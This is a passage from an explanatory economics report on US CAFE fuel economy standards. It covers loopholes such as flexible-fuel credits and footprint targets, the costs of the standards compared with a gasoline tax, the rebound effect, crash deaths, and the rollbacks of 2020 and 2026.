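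Buyers' tastes and fuel prices also mattered. The truck share fell between 2005 and 2012, when gasoline was often expensive, even though trucks still had a lower standard. It rose again after gasoline became cheaper. Sport utility vehicles that had to meet the car standard also grew from almost none of the market in 1980 to an eighth in 2023. Europe has no separate truck standard for sport utility vehicles, yet they have become just as popular there.

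The standard probably had more influence on how carmakers designed these vehicles. A small sport utility vehicle often counts as a car with two-wheel drive and as a truck with four-wheel drive. Of those that weigh 4,000 pounds or less by EPA's measure, which includes a 300-pound load, 77 percent qualified as trucks in 2024, the highest share since at least 2000. That share isn't conclusive evidence of the standard's influence, because many drivers want four-wheel drive for snow.

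The best defence of a separate truck standard is that a vehicle built to tow or carry heavy loads needs more fuel. But a lower standard encourages people who don't need such a vehicle to buy one, which can make crashes with smaller cars more dangerous. The Mackinac Center cites Jacobsen's estimate that raising the separate standards by 1 mpg would cause 150 more deaths a year, while raising a single standard by the same amount would cause almost none.

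### Too heavy for the standards

Congress applied CAFE to vehicles rated at up to 6,000 pounds fully loaded. It told the Secretary of Transportation to include those between 6,000 and 10,000 pounds if a standard was feasible and would save significant energy. NHTSA set the limit at 8,500 pounds. That exempted large pickups, which many people bought for work, but also the Ford Excursion, the GMC Yukon XL and the Hummer H2. Many of the exempt models exceeded the limit by no more than 100 pounds. Makers of exempt vehicles also didn't have to put a mileage label in the window.

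MacKenzie and colleagues estimated that these heavier vehicles would have averaged about 17 mpg in the CAFE test. Meeting the light-truck standard would have saved about 890 million gallons of fuel in 2005. The figure is rough because nobody had to report these vehicles' mileage, but it is far smaller than the effect of the lower standard for light trucks.

In 2011 NHTSA brought sport utility vehicles and passenger vans of up to 10,000 pounds into the light-truck class, though not the heaviest pickups. By then carmakers were selling few of the newly covered vehicles, only 6,500 in the 2012 model year, and including them lowered average mileage by just 0.01 mpg.

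### Credit for ethanol that few drivers bought

Carmakers wouldn't build alternative-fuel vehicles because drivers couldn't buy the fuel, and fuel companies wouldn't open stations because there were no vehicles to use them. To try to solve this problem, Congress passed the Alternative Motor Fuels Act in 1988, which gave carmakers extra CAFE credit for "dual-fuel" vehicles. Nearly all of those they built were flexible-fuel vehicles, which can run on gasoline or on E85, a blend of 85 percent ethanol and 15 percent gasoline.

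The formula assumed that these vehicles would use each fuel half of the time. It counted only 15 percent of each gallon of E85 as fuel:

credited mpg = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ G + 0.5 ÷ (E ÷ 0.15))

Here G is the vehicle's mileage on gasoline and E is its mileage on E85. A truck that gets 20 mpg on gasoline might get 15 on E85, which contains less energy per gallon. Dividing 15 by 0.15 gives 100 mpg. The two terms are 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.025 and 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.005. They add up to 0.03, so the truck counts as 1 ÷ 0.03 = 33.3 mpg.

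That would be a fair measure of gasoline use if owners drove half their miles on E85. According to MacKenzie and colleagues, owners used E85 about 0.8 percent of the time in 2004. Even at 1 percent, the truck would travel only 20.2 miles per gallon of gasoline.

| Flexible-fuel vehicle | CAFE test mpg | Credited mpg |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 Chevrolet Tahoe, four-wheel drive | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| 2004 Ford Explorer, four-wheel drive | 19.9 | 33.1 |
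| 2003 Dodge Caravan | 24.6 | 40.8 |
| 2003 Ford Taurus | 26.0 | 42.9 |

Carmakers responded much faster than fuel companies. The U.S. Department of Transportation's 2002 report to Congress, *Effects of the Alternative Motor Fuels Act CAFE Incentives Policy*, found that about 1.2 million dual-fuel vehicles were on the road, but only 121 of some 176,000 gas stations sold E85. Many owners did not know their vehicles could use E85. It also usually cost more than gasoline for the same amount of energy.

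Congress had capped the benefit of flexible-fuel credits at 1.2 mpg per fleet, but MacKenzie and colleagues estimated that the credits still increased American oil use by 78,000 barrels a day in 2004. They also calculated that DaimlerChrysler, Ford and GM had avoided about $1.6 billion in fines since 1998 by spending about $470 million on flexible-fuel equipment.

The Department of Transportation was less certain about the effect. It estimated that petroleum use had risen by about 1 percent if companies had used the credits to let the rest of their vehicles burn more fuel. But without the credits, companies might have built the same vehicles and paid the fines, in which case the credits had increased fuel use little or not at all. The department also thought it useful to have vehicles that could run on ethanol in case of a gasoline shortage.

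The National Academy of Sciences recommended ending the credits in 2001. Instead, NHTSA's *Automotive Fuel Economy Manufacturing Incentives for Alternative Fueled Vehicles* (2004) extended them with a lower cap of 0.9 mpg. Congress restored the 1.2 mpg cap in 2005, later reduced it in steps, and ended the credits after the 2019 model year.

### What the credit revealed about costs

Carmakers rarely disclose what it costs them to meet a standard. Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, used the flexible-fuel credit to estimate that cost. A company minimizing its compliance costs will use the credit until another mile per gallon costs the same whether it adds ethanol equipment or makes its vehicles more efficient. Since the cost of the equipment is known, it can be used to infer the cost of improving efficiency.

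To raise the average of a fleet of the 20-mpg trucks in the earlier example to 21 mpg, a company must make about 12 percent of them flexible-fuel vehicles. At MacKenzie and colleagues' figure of $125 for the equipment, that costs roughly $15 per truck across the whole fleet. Anderson and Sallee estimate $9 to $27 a vehicle for the actual fleets. In their earlier draft, *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (2009), they gave $8 to $28 and pointed out that this was well below the fine of $55 per mile per gallon, which other researchers had used as the cost of complying.

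The method works only if a company can still add more flexible-fuel vehicles. A company that has reached the 1.2 mpg cap may be paying much more for its next improvement. No company had reached the cap by the time of the government's 2002 report, which supports the assumption for the early years. The result also applies only to a small increase in the standards of that period, so it can't be multiplied by ten to find the cost of a 10 mpg increase.

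Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, finds it odd that carmakers did not fully use such a cheap credit. The standards may have barely constrained them when gasoline was expensive, since buyers already wanted more efficient vehicles. Or companies may have missed a chance to save money, in which case the credit's cost would be a poor guide to what they were paying for other improvements.

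### A reason to build larger vehicles

Under the footprint system, a company can lower a vehicle's mileage target by lengthening its wheelbase or moving its wheels farther apart. *Design incentives to increase vehicle size* (Whitefoot and Skerlos, 2012) models competing carmakers to test whether this would be profitable. In the model, companies could change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology or give up some acceleration to save fuel.

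How carmakers complied depended on how much buyers valued size and performance, so Whitefoot and Skerlos ran 21 scenarios with 473 vehicles. Vehicles grew in 20 of them, according to the news site Science & Enterprise. In the scenarios, the average footprint by 2014 was 1 to 16 square feet larger, which reduced average fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg. In *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (2011), a University of Michigan news release, Skerlos compared the extra emissions to those of three to ten coal-fired power plants.

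Actual vehicles have grown much less than most of that range. According to the EPA, the average footprint rose by 0.8 square feet between 2008 and 2014, and by 2.6 between 2008 and 2024. The first increase was smaller than in any of the 20 scenarios, and the second was near the bottom of the range. Carmakers need several years to redesign a vehicle, so 2014 was an early test, but the largest predictions now look implausible.

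Part of the growth came from people switching to larger types of vehicle. Within each type, the average footprint grew by 3.3 to 5.2 percent between 2008 and 2024. A 3.5 percent increase, about 1.7 square feet, would raise a typical vehicle's fuel allowance by roughly 3 percent under the curves in NHTSA's 2012 rule. The footprint system can't have caused all of the growth, because many buyers wanted more room anyway.

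Japan provides clearer evidence that carmakers change a vehicle's design to get an easier target. Its standards depend on weight and fall in steps, so adding a few pounds can move a car into a class with a lower target. The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago found that carmakers clustered their models just above the weights where the target drops. The American curves are smooth, so they don't produce such clusters. Each extra square foot of footprint also lowers the American target only slightly, whereas a small weight increase near a Japanese threshold can lower the target a lot.

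According to Resources for the Future, the defence of footprint targets is that they reward lighter materials and give companies less reason to comply by selling smaller cars, which may be less safe. The targets also protect companies that specialize in large vehicles. But the International Council on Clean Transportation, in *Bad policy ideas that refuse to die*, rejects the common claim that the United States chose footprint to favour American carmakers.

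A single standard for vehicles of every size would remove the incentive to enlarge them, but it would cost makers of large vehicles more. Trading could reduce that cost by letting them buy credits from makers of small cars. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) describes a study that concluded a single standard with trading would be cheaper and more effective than footprint targets.

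### Test mileage and road mileage

Carmakers have to meet CAFE standards in a laboratory test that has hardly changed since the early 1970s. EPA estimates that new vehicles got 85.2 percent of their test mileage on the road in 1975, but only 74.3 percent by the mid-2020s. The gap is particularly large for very efficient cars such as the 2024 Toyota Prius, which gets 80 mpg in the test and about 56 mpg on the road.

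Carmakers did not cause most of the widening gap between test and on-road fuel economy. EPA attributes it to factors including higher speed limits, more aggressive driving, congestion and greater use of air conditioning. The agency did not measure how each factor changed from year to year, but assumed that the overall effect grew steadily from 1986 to 2004. Still, an old test gives companies more reason to save fuel at the speeds and temperatures it covers than during fast driving on hot days.

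The old test at least keeps the standards consistent. A more realistic test would lower every car's rating, which would make the standards much stricter unless NHTSA adjusted them to match.

### Electric cars that counted more than once

EPA's greenhouse-gas rules counted each battery-electric car sold in 2017 as two cars, a multiplier that fell to 1.5 by 2021. Suppose a company sold 95 gasoline cars that emitted 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile and five electric cars that counted as zero grams. Its true average was 237.5 grams, but counting the electric cars twice lowered it to 226. The Mackinac Center also objects to counting electric cars as zero, because generating their electricity can produce emissions. Regulators accepted the lost savings to help a new technology into the market.

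CAFE had no such multiplier, but it used a generous conversion from electricity to gasoline. Under a Department of Energy rule from 2000, an electric car that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of gasoline counted as about 240 mpg. The effect on a fleet's average was smaller than that rating suggests. If five such cars joined 95 gasoline cars that got 30 mpg, the harmonic average would be 31.4 mpg with the electric cars rated at 240 mpg and 31.1 mpg with them rated at 100.

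A larger loss comes from averaging. If a company barely meets the standard, each electric car it sells lets it sell gasoline cars that use more fuel, and those cars may burn most of the gasoline that the electric car saves.

### Saving, moving and trading credits

Companies can also meet a standard with compliance credits from another year, another fleet or another company. Unlike credits for unused ethanol, these usually represent fuel that somebody has saved. They let a company time its improvements to fit its model redesigns, or let the companies that can save fuel most cheaply save more of it.

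Banking credits still raises fuel use slightly because NHTSA counts them in miles per gallon. In Jacobsen's example, a company that averages 28.5 mpg in one year can average 26.5 in another under a standard of 27.5. Over 10,000 miles, each car from the better year uses 12.8 gallons less than a car that just meets the standard, while each car from the worse year uses 13.7 gallons more. The company complies, but each pair of cars, one from each year, burns about a gallon more than two cars that just meet the standard. Congress avoided this problem for trades between companies by requiring that the trades preserve total oil savings.

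Before Congress allowed transfers between fleets, a company could get a similar result by changing where it bought parts. According to the Mackinac Center, Ford put enough foreign parts in its large Crown Victoria for the car to count as an import, so that it could average the car's fuel economy with that of its efficient small imports. The rule separating domestic and imported fleets was meant to keep small-car production in America, but it gave Ford a reason to buy parts for a large car abroad.

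A more serious problem arises when a company earns credits for improvements it would have made anyway. If high gasoline prices raise its fleet's fuel economy above the standard, it can save the credits and use them after prices fall. The standard then delays some of the fuel use it was supposed to prevent.

### Paying the fine

Some European luxury carmakers regularly paid fines instead of complying. The fine was $55 per car for each mile per gallon below the standard, so a company that missed by 5 mpg owed $275 a car, which made little difference to someone buying an expensive sedan.

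GM, Ford and Chrysler behaved differently from the foreign companies that paid fines. Jacobsen assumes that breaking the law would have hurt them more than the fine alone, because it could have damaged their reputations, exposed them to lawsuits, and weakened their influence in Washington. Foreign companies may have had less to lose. Letting companies pay the fine had an economic advantage, because it limited how much any of them had to spend to save a gallon of gasoline.

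But letting some companies pay fines also reduced the fuel saved when others complied. In Jacobsen's model, when Detroit sells fewer large, powerful vehicles to comply, companies that pay fines or easily meet the standard sell more of them. Those companies' customers therefore burn some of the fuel that Detroit's customers save.

### How much of the improvement was lost?

The shift toward trucks had the largest effect that can be measured from sales data. If new vehicles in 2005 had been the same mix of sedans, SUVs, vans and pickups as in 1985, they would have averaged 21.3 mpg in real driving instead of 19.9. This shift cancelled about 12 percent of the reduction in fuel use per mile that carmakers achieved between 1975 and 1985.

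The shift toward trucks mattered even more after standards started to rise again. Average mileage rose from 22.3 mpg in 2011 to 26.0 in 2022. With the 2011 mix of vehicle types, it would have reached about 28.0, so the shift removed roughly a third of the possible gain. Resources for the Future reports a similar EPA estimate that larger vehicles and the move to trucks had raised average emission rates by about 10 percent. These figures are upper limits for the effect of the rules, because buyers would have made some of the same choices anyway.

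Flexible-fuel credits and the exemption for heavy vehicles together wasted about 140,000 barrels of oil a day in the mid-2000s, by MacKenzie and colleagues' estimates, compared with about a million for the lower truck standard. Whitefoot and Skerlos predicted that larger footprints would reduce fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg, a big part of the 7.1 mpg increase planned between 2008 and 2016, but vehicles have not grown enough to cause a loss at the higher end of that range.

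The widening gap between laboratory and real-world fuel use removed about a tenth of the official improvement. Between 1975 and 2024, fuel use per mile fell by about 58 percent in the CAFE test and 52 percent in real driving.

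## What did the standards cost, and would a fuel tax have cost less?

Most economists who have compared CAFE standards with a gasoline tax find that the tax would save the same amount of fuel at lower cost. Estimates of the difference range from a few percent to a factor of 50, depending mainly on whether carmakers can improve their technology in response. Recent studies nevertheless find that the standards in force since 2012 did more good than harm, mostly because buyers undervalue the fuel they will save.

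### Why economists prefer a tax

A driver whose car gets 25 mpg pays 12 cents a mile for fuel when gasoline costs $3 a gallon. A standard that puts this driver in a 30-mpg car lowers the cost to 10 cents, which makes a few more trips worth taking. A tax of 50 cents a gallon raises the cost in the old car to 14 cents, which gives the driver a reason to drive less now and to choose a more efficient car next time.

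A fuel tax also affects every car on the road from the day it starts, while a standard applies only to new ones. *The Economic Costs of Fuel Economy Standards Versus a Gasoline Tax* (Austin and Dinan, 2003), a Congressional Budget Office study, assumes that replacing the whole fleet takes about 14 years. A standard can even keep old cars in use longer. If carmakers raise the prices of large new vehicles to sell fewer of them, large used ones become more valuable and their owners scrap them later.

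Companies' costs differ too. Suppose saving another gallon costs one carmaker 50 cents and a second carmaker $2. If the first saved one more gallon and the second saved one fewer, gasoline use would stay the same and total costs would fall by $1.50. Separate targets for each company don't bring about this shift, but a tax does, because each company adds technology until saving the next gallon costs as much as its customers will pay to save it. Credit trading works much the same way, and Austin and Dinan estimate that it would cut the cost of higher standards by 16 percent.

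Economists do not count the money a tax raises as a cost, since the government can return it or use it to cut other taxes. They count only the value of the driving and other benefits that people give up. For a modest tax this is roughly

cost = ½ × tax per gallon × gallons saved

With an 11-cent tax, drivers give up gallons that were worth up to 11 cents more to them than the old price, so they lose an average of about 5.5 cents on each gallon saved. A tax half as large would halve that average loss and save about half as many gallons, so the total cost rises with the square of the tax.

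### What the main studies found

*The Effects of the Corporate Average Fuel Efficiency Standards* (Goldberg 1996, published in a journal in 1998) is the main study that does not support the case for a tax. Goldberg used a household survey from 1984 to 1990 to model which cars people bought and how far they drove, and combined this with a model of carmakers competing on price. In the short run, changes in fuel costs affected which cars people bought but barely affected how much they drove. To save as much fuel as CAFE, the gasoline tax would have had to rise by 780 percent.

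Austin and Dinan modeled 60 vehicles from the five largest carmakers and a sixth that represented most of the others. They let companies change prices and technology but held vehicle weight and power fixed. Cutting gasoline use by 10 percent would require standards of about 31.3 mpg for cars and 24.5 mpg for light trucks. In the long run, those standards would cost $3.6 billion a year, or $228 per new vehicle, beyond the value of the fuel saved. Credit trading would lower the cost to $3.0 billion. A 46-cent fuel tax would save the same amount of fuel for $2.9 billion.

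The tax has a much larger advantage in the years before the fleet turns over. Austin and Dinan estimate that over the first 14 years it would save 90.5 billion gallons at a cost of $21.0 billion, while standards with trading would save 63.6 billion gallons at a cost of $28.9 billion. By the formula above, a smaller tax that saved the same amount as the standards would cost about $10 billion, or 64 percent less. That agrees with the 60 to 70 percent advantage that Jacobsen reports from Austin and Dinan's 2005 journal article.

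The estimate least favourable to CAFE comes from *Short- and Long-Range Impacts of Increases in the Corporate Average Fuel Economy* (Kleit, 2002), which General Motors funded. Kleit estimated that raising both standards by 3 mpg, with time to improve technology, would save 5.1 billion gallons a year at a cost of $3 billion. An 11-cent fuel tax would save as much for $275 million. If companies had to raise mileage by 1 mpg within one to three years, they could do it only by changing prices to sell more small vehicles, which would cost $33.9 billion a year, compared with $670 million for a 23-cent tax.

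Jacobsen modelled 20,429 households, seven producers and the market for used cars over ten years. In the model, raising the standards by 1 mpg cut gasoline use by 0.8 percent in the first year and 3.4 percent by the tenth. Jacobsen ran the model with technology fixed and again with technology that could improve, which isolates the effect of allowing improvement.

| Study | Change examined | Can technology improve? | Cost of the standard relative to a tax |
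|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Existing standards | No | No ratio given; tax must rise 780% |
| Austin and Dinan | 10% less gasoline, long run | Yes | 1.2 times; nearly equal with trading |
| Kleit | 1 mpg, short run | No | 50 times |
| Kleit | 3 mpg, long run | Yes | 11 times |
| Jacobsen | 1 mpg, tenth year | No | More than 6 times |
| Jacobsen | 1 mpg, tenth year | Yes | 3.3 times |

Holding technology fixed makes a standard look expensive because a company can comply only by persuading customers to buy vehicles they like less. Klier and Linn (2013), in *Technological Change, Vehicle Characteristics, and the Opportunity Costs of Fuel Economy Standards*, also find that across earlier research, the tax's advantage is smaller in models where carmakers have more ways to comply. Carmakers did adopt a great deal of technology, so the ratios of 50 and 6 are a poor guide to what the standards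 cost over decades.

Different assumptions, rather than the technology itself, explain why Kleit's long-run ratio is 11 and Austin and Dinan's is 1.2. Kleit took costs from a consulting firm, Sierra Research, which thought nearly every technology available by 2010 would cost more than the fuel it saved. Austin and Dinan used the National Research Council's more favourable estimates. Kleit also assumed that the existing standards were already forcing companies to build more efficient vehicles than their customers wanted, so even a small further increase would be costly. Austin and Dinan assumed that the standards were just short of having that effect. The ratio also depends on the size of the change, because a small tax costs very little per gallon saved.

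The price of gasoline affects the estimated cost of the standards as much as the design of the model does. Jacobsen used data from 1997 to 2001, when gasoline cost about $1.45 a gallon, and found that another mile per gallon cost Detroit's companies several hundred dollars a vehicle. Anderson and Sallee's estimate, based on the ethanol credit, was under $30. When Jacobsen raised the price of gasoline in the model to $3.50, the standard stopped constraining Ford's cars and GM's trucks, and the cost to the other Detroit fleets fell by more than half.

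### Who pays

A standard raises costs for people who buy used cars as well as for new-car buyers, who tend to be richer. In Jacobsen's model, producers bear 44 percent of the cost in the first year, and households at every income level lose a similar share of their income. Over time, fewer large vehicles reach the used market, and used-car prices rise. By the tenth year, producers bear less than 20 percent, and the poorest households lose more than three times as large a share of their income as the richest.

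A gasoline tax also takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones unless the government returns the money. Jacobsen assumed that the government would return it in equal payments to households. A fuel-economy standard raises almost no money to return.

### If buyers undervalue fuel savings

Suppose a device adds $800 to the price of a car and saves 50 gallons a year. At $3 a gallon, that is $150 a year, worth about $1,310 over 14 years at a 7 percent discount rate. A buyer who counts only the first three years of savings values the device at $450 and refuses it. A standard that forces the carmaker to install it leaves this buyer about $510 better off, not counting the benefit of burning less oil.

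A fuel tax would have to be $2.33 a gallon to persuade the same buyer. The three years of savings amount to 150 gallons, so gasoline would have to cost $5.33 a gallon before the device seemed worth $800. A tax that high would also discourage a lot of worthwhile driving.

Austin and Dinan, Kleit and Jacobsen all rule out this possibility by assuming that companies already offer every improvement that buyers would gain from. When Austin and Dinan first ran their model without that assumption, the companies in it voluntarily raised the mileage of cars by about 3.2 mpg, so a moderately higher standard would have cost nothing. Because real carmakers had spent 15 years using such technology for power and weight, the economists removed it from the model. In the final version, a 32-mpg car standard costs nearly $2 billion a year.

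They had good reason to do so, because a model that predicts large voluntary gains in fuel economy is plainly wrong about what carmakers do. But carmakers may behave this way either because buyers value power more than fuel savings, as Austin and Dinan believe, or because buyers misjudge how much fuel they will save. A standard leaves buyers worse off only in the first case. The evidence on how buyers value fuel economy, discussed earlier, is mixed.

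The other defence of standards is that a large fuel tax increase may be politically impossible. Congress did not raise the federal gasoline tax above 18.4 cents a gallon between 1993 and 2025, and Goldberg doubted that a 780 percent increase would be feasible. This is a reason to compare the standards with doing nothing, and in that comparison their own costs and benefits matter more than their cost relative to a tax.

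### The horsepower buyers gave up

Forcing a carmaker to save the buyer $1,310 of fuel yields a gain of only $310 if the same engineering could have added power worth $1,000 to the buyer. Economists call the lost power an opportunity cost. Older studies mostly left it out because they compared vehicles before and after a standard rose, and power had usually not fallen.

Klier and Linn compared two scenarios for 2012. In one, the standards stay at their 2007 level and American carmakers use all their new technology for more power. In the other, the standards raise mileage by 10 percent. For light trucks, the forgone power was worth about as much to buyers as the fuel they saved, while for cars it was worth less than the fuel. The loss would have been two or three times larger if the standards had not also sped up the adoption of technology. Simply comparing trucks in 2007 and 2012 would have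 shown a gain of $69 instead of a loss, because trucks became more powerful even under the tighter standards.

Klier and Linn used a low estimate of what people pay for horsepower, so the true loss could be larger. They also assumed that buyers fully value fuel savings, and they left out the benefits of burning less oil. Their estimate therefore covers what buyers gave up, not whether the standards were worthwhile overall.

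In *Have US Fuel Economy and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards Improved Social Welfare?*, Resources for the Future economists Leard, Linn and Springel (2020) studied the standards for 2012 to 2016, which raised mileage by 13 percent. Their model lets carmakers change prices, add technology or trade power for mileage. They found that, counting the fuel savings buyers had overlooked, the standards cut carbon dioxide at a cost of $6 a metric ton, or about 5 cents per gallon saved. Jacobsen's estimate, which assumes buyers overlook no fuel savings, is $222 a ton, or about $2 a gallon.

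The researchers compared the actual 2016 market with one in which the standards had stayed at their 2012 level. Benefits exceeded costs by about $4 billion a year, according to their summary in Resources, *Proposed Rollback Fuel Economy Standards Ignores Their Societal Benefits*. Most of the cost to buyers was lost horsepower. If the standards had not tightened, horsepower would have been about 30 percent higher by 2016.

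Knittel's elasticities, described earlier, suggest that trading away this much power could have produced most of the gain. Giving up 30 percent of a car's horsepower raises its mileage by about 10 percent (0.7^−0.262 = 1.098). The claim that power would otherwise have grown by 30 percent in five years is harder to accept. That is 5.4 percent a year, compared with 3.3 percent a year between 1987 and 2006, when gasoline was mostly cheap and the standards barely changed. The 2020 study may therefore overestimate how much power buyers lost, and if so, the standards cost less than it estimates.

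The later version, *Vehicle Attribute Tradeoffs and the Distributional Effects of US Fuel Economy* (Leard, Linn and Springel, 2023), extended the study to 2022. It again found that most of the improvement came from giving up horsepower, and that most of the social benefit arose because buyers undervalue fuel savings. Resources' *Who has benefited the most from the tighter federal fuel economy* reports that power was about 20 percent lower than it would have been otherwise, and that the average buyer would pay for only about three years of fuel savings. Society gained $83 billion from the tighter standards for vehicles sold in 2022.

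That last figure looks too high. Americans bought about 14 million new vehicles in 2022, so it amounts to roughly $6,000 per vehicle. A vehicle driven 200,000 miles at 33.3 mpg instead of 25 saves 2,000 gallons, which is also worth $6,000 at $3 a gallon. Discounting would lower that amount, as would subtracting the cost of the technology and the value of the lost horsepower. The estimate could be right only if the avoided carbon emissions were worth a great deal.

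The 2023 version also reverses Jacobsen's finding about who bears the cost. Poorer households still face higher used-car prices, but they gain more overall than richer households because they care much less about horsepower.

Two of the same economists were less optimistic about the benefit to buyers in *How Much Do Consumers Value Fuel Economy and Performance?* (Leard, Linn and Zhou, 2023). The paper also finds that buyers undervalue fuel savings, but that they value performance highly. For buyers, the performance they gave up roughly offset the fuel savings, leaving no net gain from the standards after 2012. If so, the case for those standards rests on lower carbon emissions and oil use.

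### The rebound effect

When a car uses less fuel per mile, its owner tends to drive it more. Economists measure this rebound effect, r, as the percentage rise in miles driven when the fuel cost of a mile falls by 1 percent. With the price of gasoline unchanged,

new fuel use = old fuel use × (old mpg ÷ new mpg)^(1 − r)

A car driven 12,000 miles a year at 25 mpg uses 480 gallons. At 30 mpg it would use 400 if its owner drove no more. With a rebound effect of 0.1, the owner drives about 12,220 miles and uses 407 gallons. With a rebound effect of 0.2, the owner drives about 12,450 miles and uses 415 gallons. The extra driving offsets 9 percent of the fuel saving in the first case and 19 percent in the second.

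A tax has a small rebound of its own, because it leads people to buy more efficient cars. If v is the response of driving to the price of gasoline and e is the response of mileage, the total response of gasoline use is

v × (1 − e) − e

In Austin and Dinan's model, a 10 percent increase in fuel cost per mile cuts driving by about 2 percent, and a 10 percent increase in the gasoline price raises fuel economy by about 2.2 percent. Combining the two effects, a 10 percent increase in the gasoline price cuts gasoline use by nearly 4 percent (an elasticity of about −0.38), and a little over half of that cut comes from better mileage.

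Estimates of the rebound effect, the share of gasoline savings offset by extra driving, have mostly fallen over time. Kleit used 20 percent. Austin and Dinan took their figure for driving from Greene's 1997 review, but Greene later put the rebound at about 10 percent, according to *Driving Up the Cost of Clean Air*. In 2007 Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender estimated it at 5 to 10 percent, a result that Jacobsen cites. A 2017 study by Jeremy West and colleagues found that households led by the "Cash for Clunkers" programme to buy more efficient cars did not drive more, but those cars were also smaller and less powerful, which made them less appealing to drive. NHTSA assumed 20 percent in its 2020 rule and returned to 10 percent in 2022.

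Whether the rebound is 10 or 20 percent matters more for traffic than for fuel. *Driving Up the Cost of Clean Air* reports that opponents of higher standards put the cost of accidents at about $1.00, and of congestion at about $1.40, for each gallon's worth of driving. With a 10 percent rebound, drivers burn 10 gallons on extra trips for every 90 they save, so by those figures the added traffic costs 27 cents per gallon saved. With a 20 percent rebound, it costs 60 cents. The National Research Council estimated in 2002 that saving a gallon benefits society by only 26 cents.

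The comparison with a tax also depends on how much people change their driving in response to fuel costs. If they respond strongly, a standard loses more of its fuel savings to extra driving, while a tax saves more fuel by reducing driving. Jacobsen found that the cost gap narrowed but did not disappear when he assumed a weaker response.

### Crash deaths

In a 1989 article, Robert Crandall and John Graham made the best-known case that CAFE increases traffic deaths. They estimated that the standards had made 1989 cars about 500 pounds lighter than they would otherwise have been, which raised their occupants' risk of death by 14 to 27 percent. They calculated that this would cause 2,200 to 3,900 extra deaths over ten years from that model year alone.

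This is consistent with Crandall's argument that fuel prices explained the earlier rise in mileage. Gasoline was cheap by 1989, and without a standard, companies might have made their cars heavier again.

The National Research Council's 2002 committee similarly estimated that an earlier shift to lighter, smaller vehicles caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in 1993, or 3 to 6.5 percent of the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads that year. Fuel prices caused some of that shift, so the estimate includes more than the effect of the standards.

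Greene and another member, Maryann Keller, dissented because they thought the evidence was too uncertain to support such a number. In a collision, a heavy car protects its occupants partly by pushing the lighter car backwards, which makes the crash worse for the people in that car. The fact that people in heavy cars survive more often therefore doesn't show what would happen if every car lost weight. In 2014 Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 47 percent.

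Traffic deaths therefore depend on the spread of vehicle weights as well as the average. In 2017, Antonio Bento, Kenneth Gillingham and Kevin Roth found that CAFE had lowered the average weight, which reduced deaths, and had widened the spread, which increased them. The lower average had the larger effect, so on balance the standards saved lives.

This is better evidence than the older estimates because it includes the people in the other vehicle. It still requires estimating what vehicles would have weighed without CAFE, which is as hard as estimating what their mileage would have been. The effect on deaths also depends on how the standard is designed. Jacobsen finds that separate car and truck standards cause additional deaths, while a single standard causes almost none. This fits the same explanation, since a single standard moves some drivers out of trucks that endanger others. Footprint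 targets give companies less reason to sell smaller cars, so the deaths that Crandall and Graham attributed to the early standards are weak evidence about the effect of later ones.

### Where economists agree

Economists broadly agree that a gasoline tax would cost less than the standards if Congress would pass one and buyers fully valued fuel savings. They also agree that credit trading and time to improve technology make a standard cheaper. But they have not agreed on the size of the standards' effects. *The Elusive Effects of CAFE Standards* (Small, 2017) reports that decades of research had produced no consensus even on how much fuel the standards save.

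Whether the standards were worth their cost depends heavily on the value of avoiding carbon emissions. Austin and Dinan noted in 2003 that American gasoline taxes already averaged 41 cents a gallon, more than the 26 cents of harm that the National Research Council estimated from burning a gallon. If buyers were well informed, they already had enough reason to save fuel, and higher standards would make society worse off. But in 2023 EPA estimated the damage from carbon dioxide at $190 a ton, or about $1.70 per gallon of gasoline, before counting any other harm. At that value, the 3 mpg increase Kleit studied would be worth its average cost of 58 cents per gallon saved, but a cost of about $2, as Jacobsen estimated, would still be too high.

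Economists can prefer a fuel tax without supporting weaker standards. Bento (2019) concluded in testimony to Congress that the proposed rollback would not increase welfare and would raise greenhouse gas emissions and local air pollution.

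## Why were the standards cut back after 2018?

NHTSA rewrote the standards under each new president because the presidents disagreed about how strict they should be. The first Trump administration slowed the increases in 2020. The Biden administration sped them up in 2022 and extended them in 2024. The second Trump administration then cut the standards in September 2026, to a level that new vehicles had already passed. By then, Congress had reduced the fine for missing a standard to zero.

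| Rule | Model years | Yearly increase | Projected requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 2021–2026 | 1.5% | About 40 mpg in 2026 |
| 2022 | 2024–2026 | 8%, 8%, then 10% | About 49 mpg in 2026 |
| June 2024 | 2027–2031 | 2% for cars; 2% for light trucks from 2029 | 50.4 mpg in 2031 |
| September 2026 | 2022–2031 | Up to 1% | 34.9 mpg in 2031 |

### From cheap oil to $4.50 gasoline

In August 2018 EPA and NHTSA proposed freezing the standards at their 2020 level. The final rule raised them by 1.5 percent a year, instead of the roughly 5 percent planned in 2012. According to FreightWaves' *Trump completes rollback of vehicle fuel efficiency standards*, the Department of Transportation argued that oil was much cheaper than forecast in 2012, that America was producing more of it, and that buyers wanted larger vehicles. The department added that most carmakers were meeting the 2012 standards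 only by using credits. Congress created credits for this purpose, but a company can't rely on old ones indefinitely.

NHTSA (2022) reconsidered the standards on President Biden's orders and raised them by a total of 28 percent over three years. The fastest progress Knittel found in car technology was 3.5 percent a year, in the early 1980s, so companies could meet the new standards only by reducing power, using credits, or selling many more hybrids and electric cars.

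NHTSA's milder 2024 rule, *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards for Passenger Cars and Light Trucks*, raised the car standard by 2 percent a year and left the light-truck standard unchanged for two years. CBT News' *Biden administration finalizes milder fuel economy rules for trucks and SUVs* reported that Dan Becker of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, accused the agency of caving to the carmakers.

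The administration justified the 2026 cut by citing the price of new cars and a legal argument about electric ones. Cheap fuel helps explain the cuts of 1986–89 and 2020, but not this one. The fight over the Strait of Hormuz had raised gasoline to close to $4.50 a gallon when the department announced the new rule, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026).

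### A fine of zero

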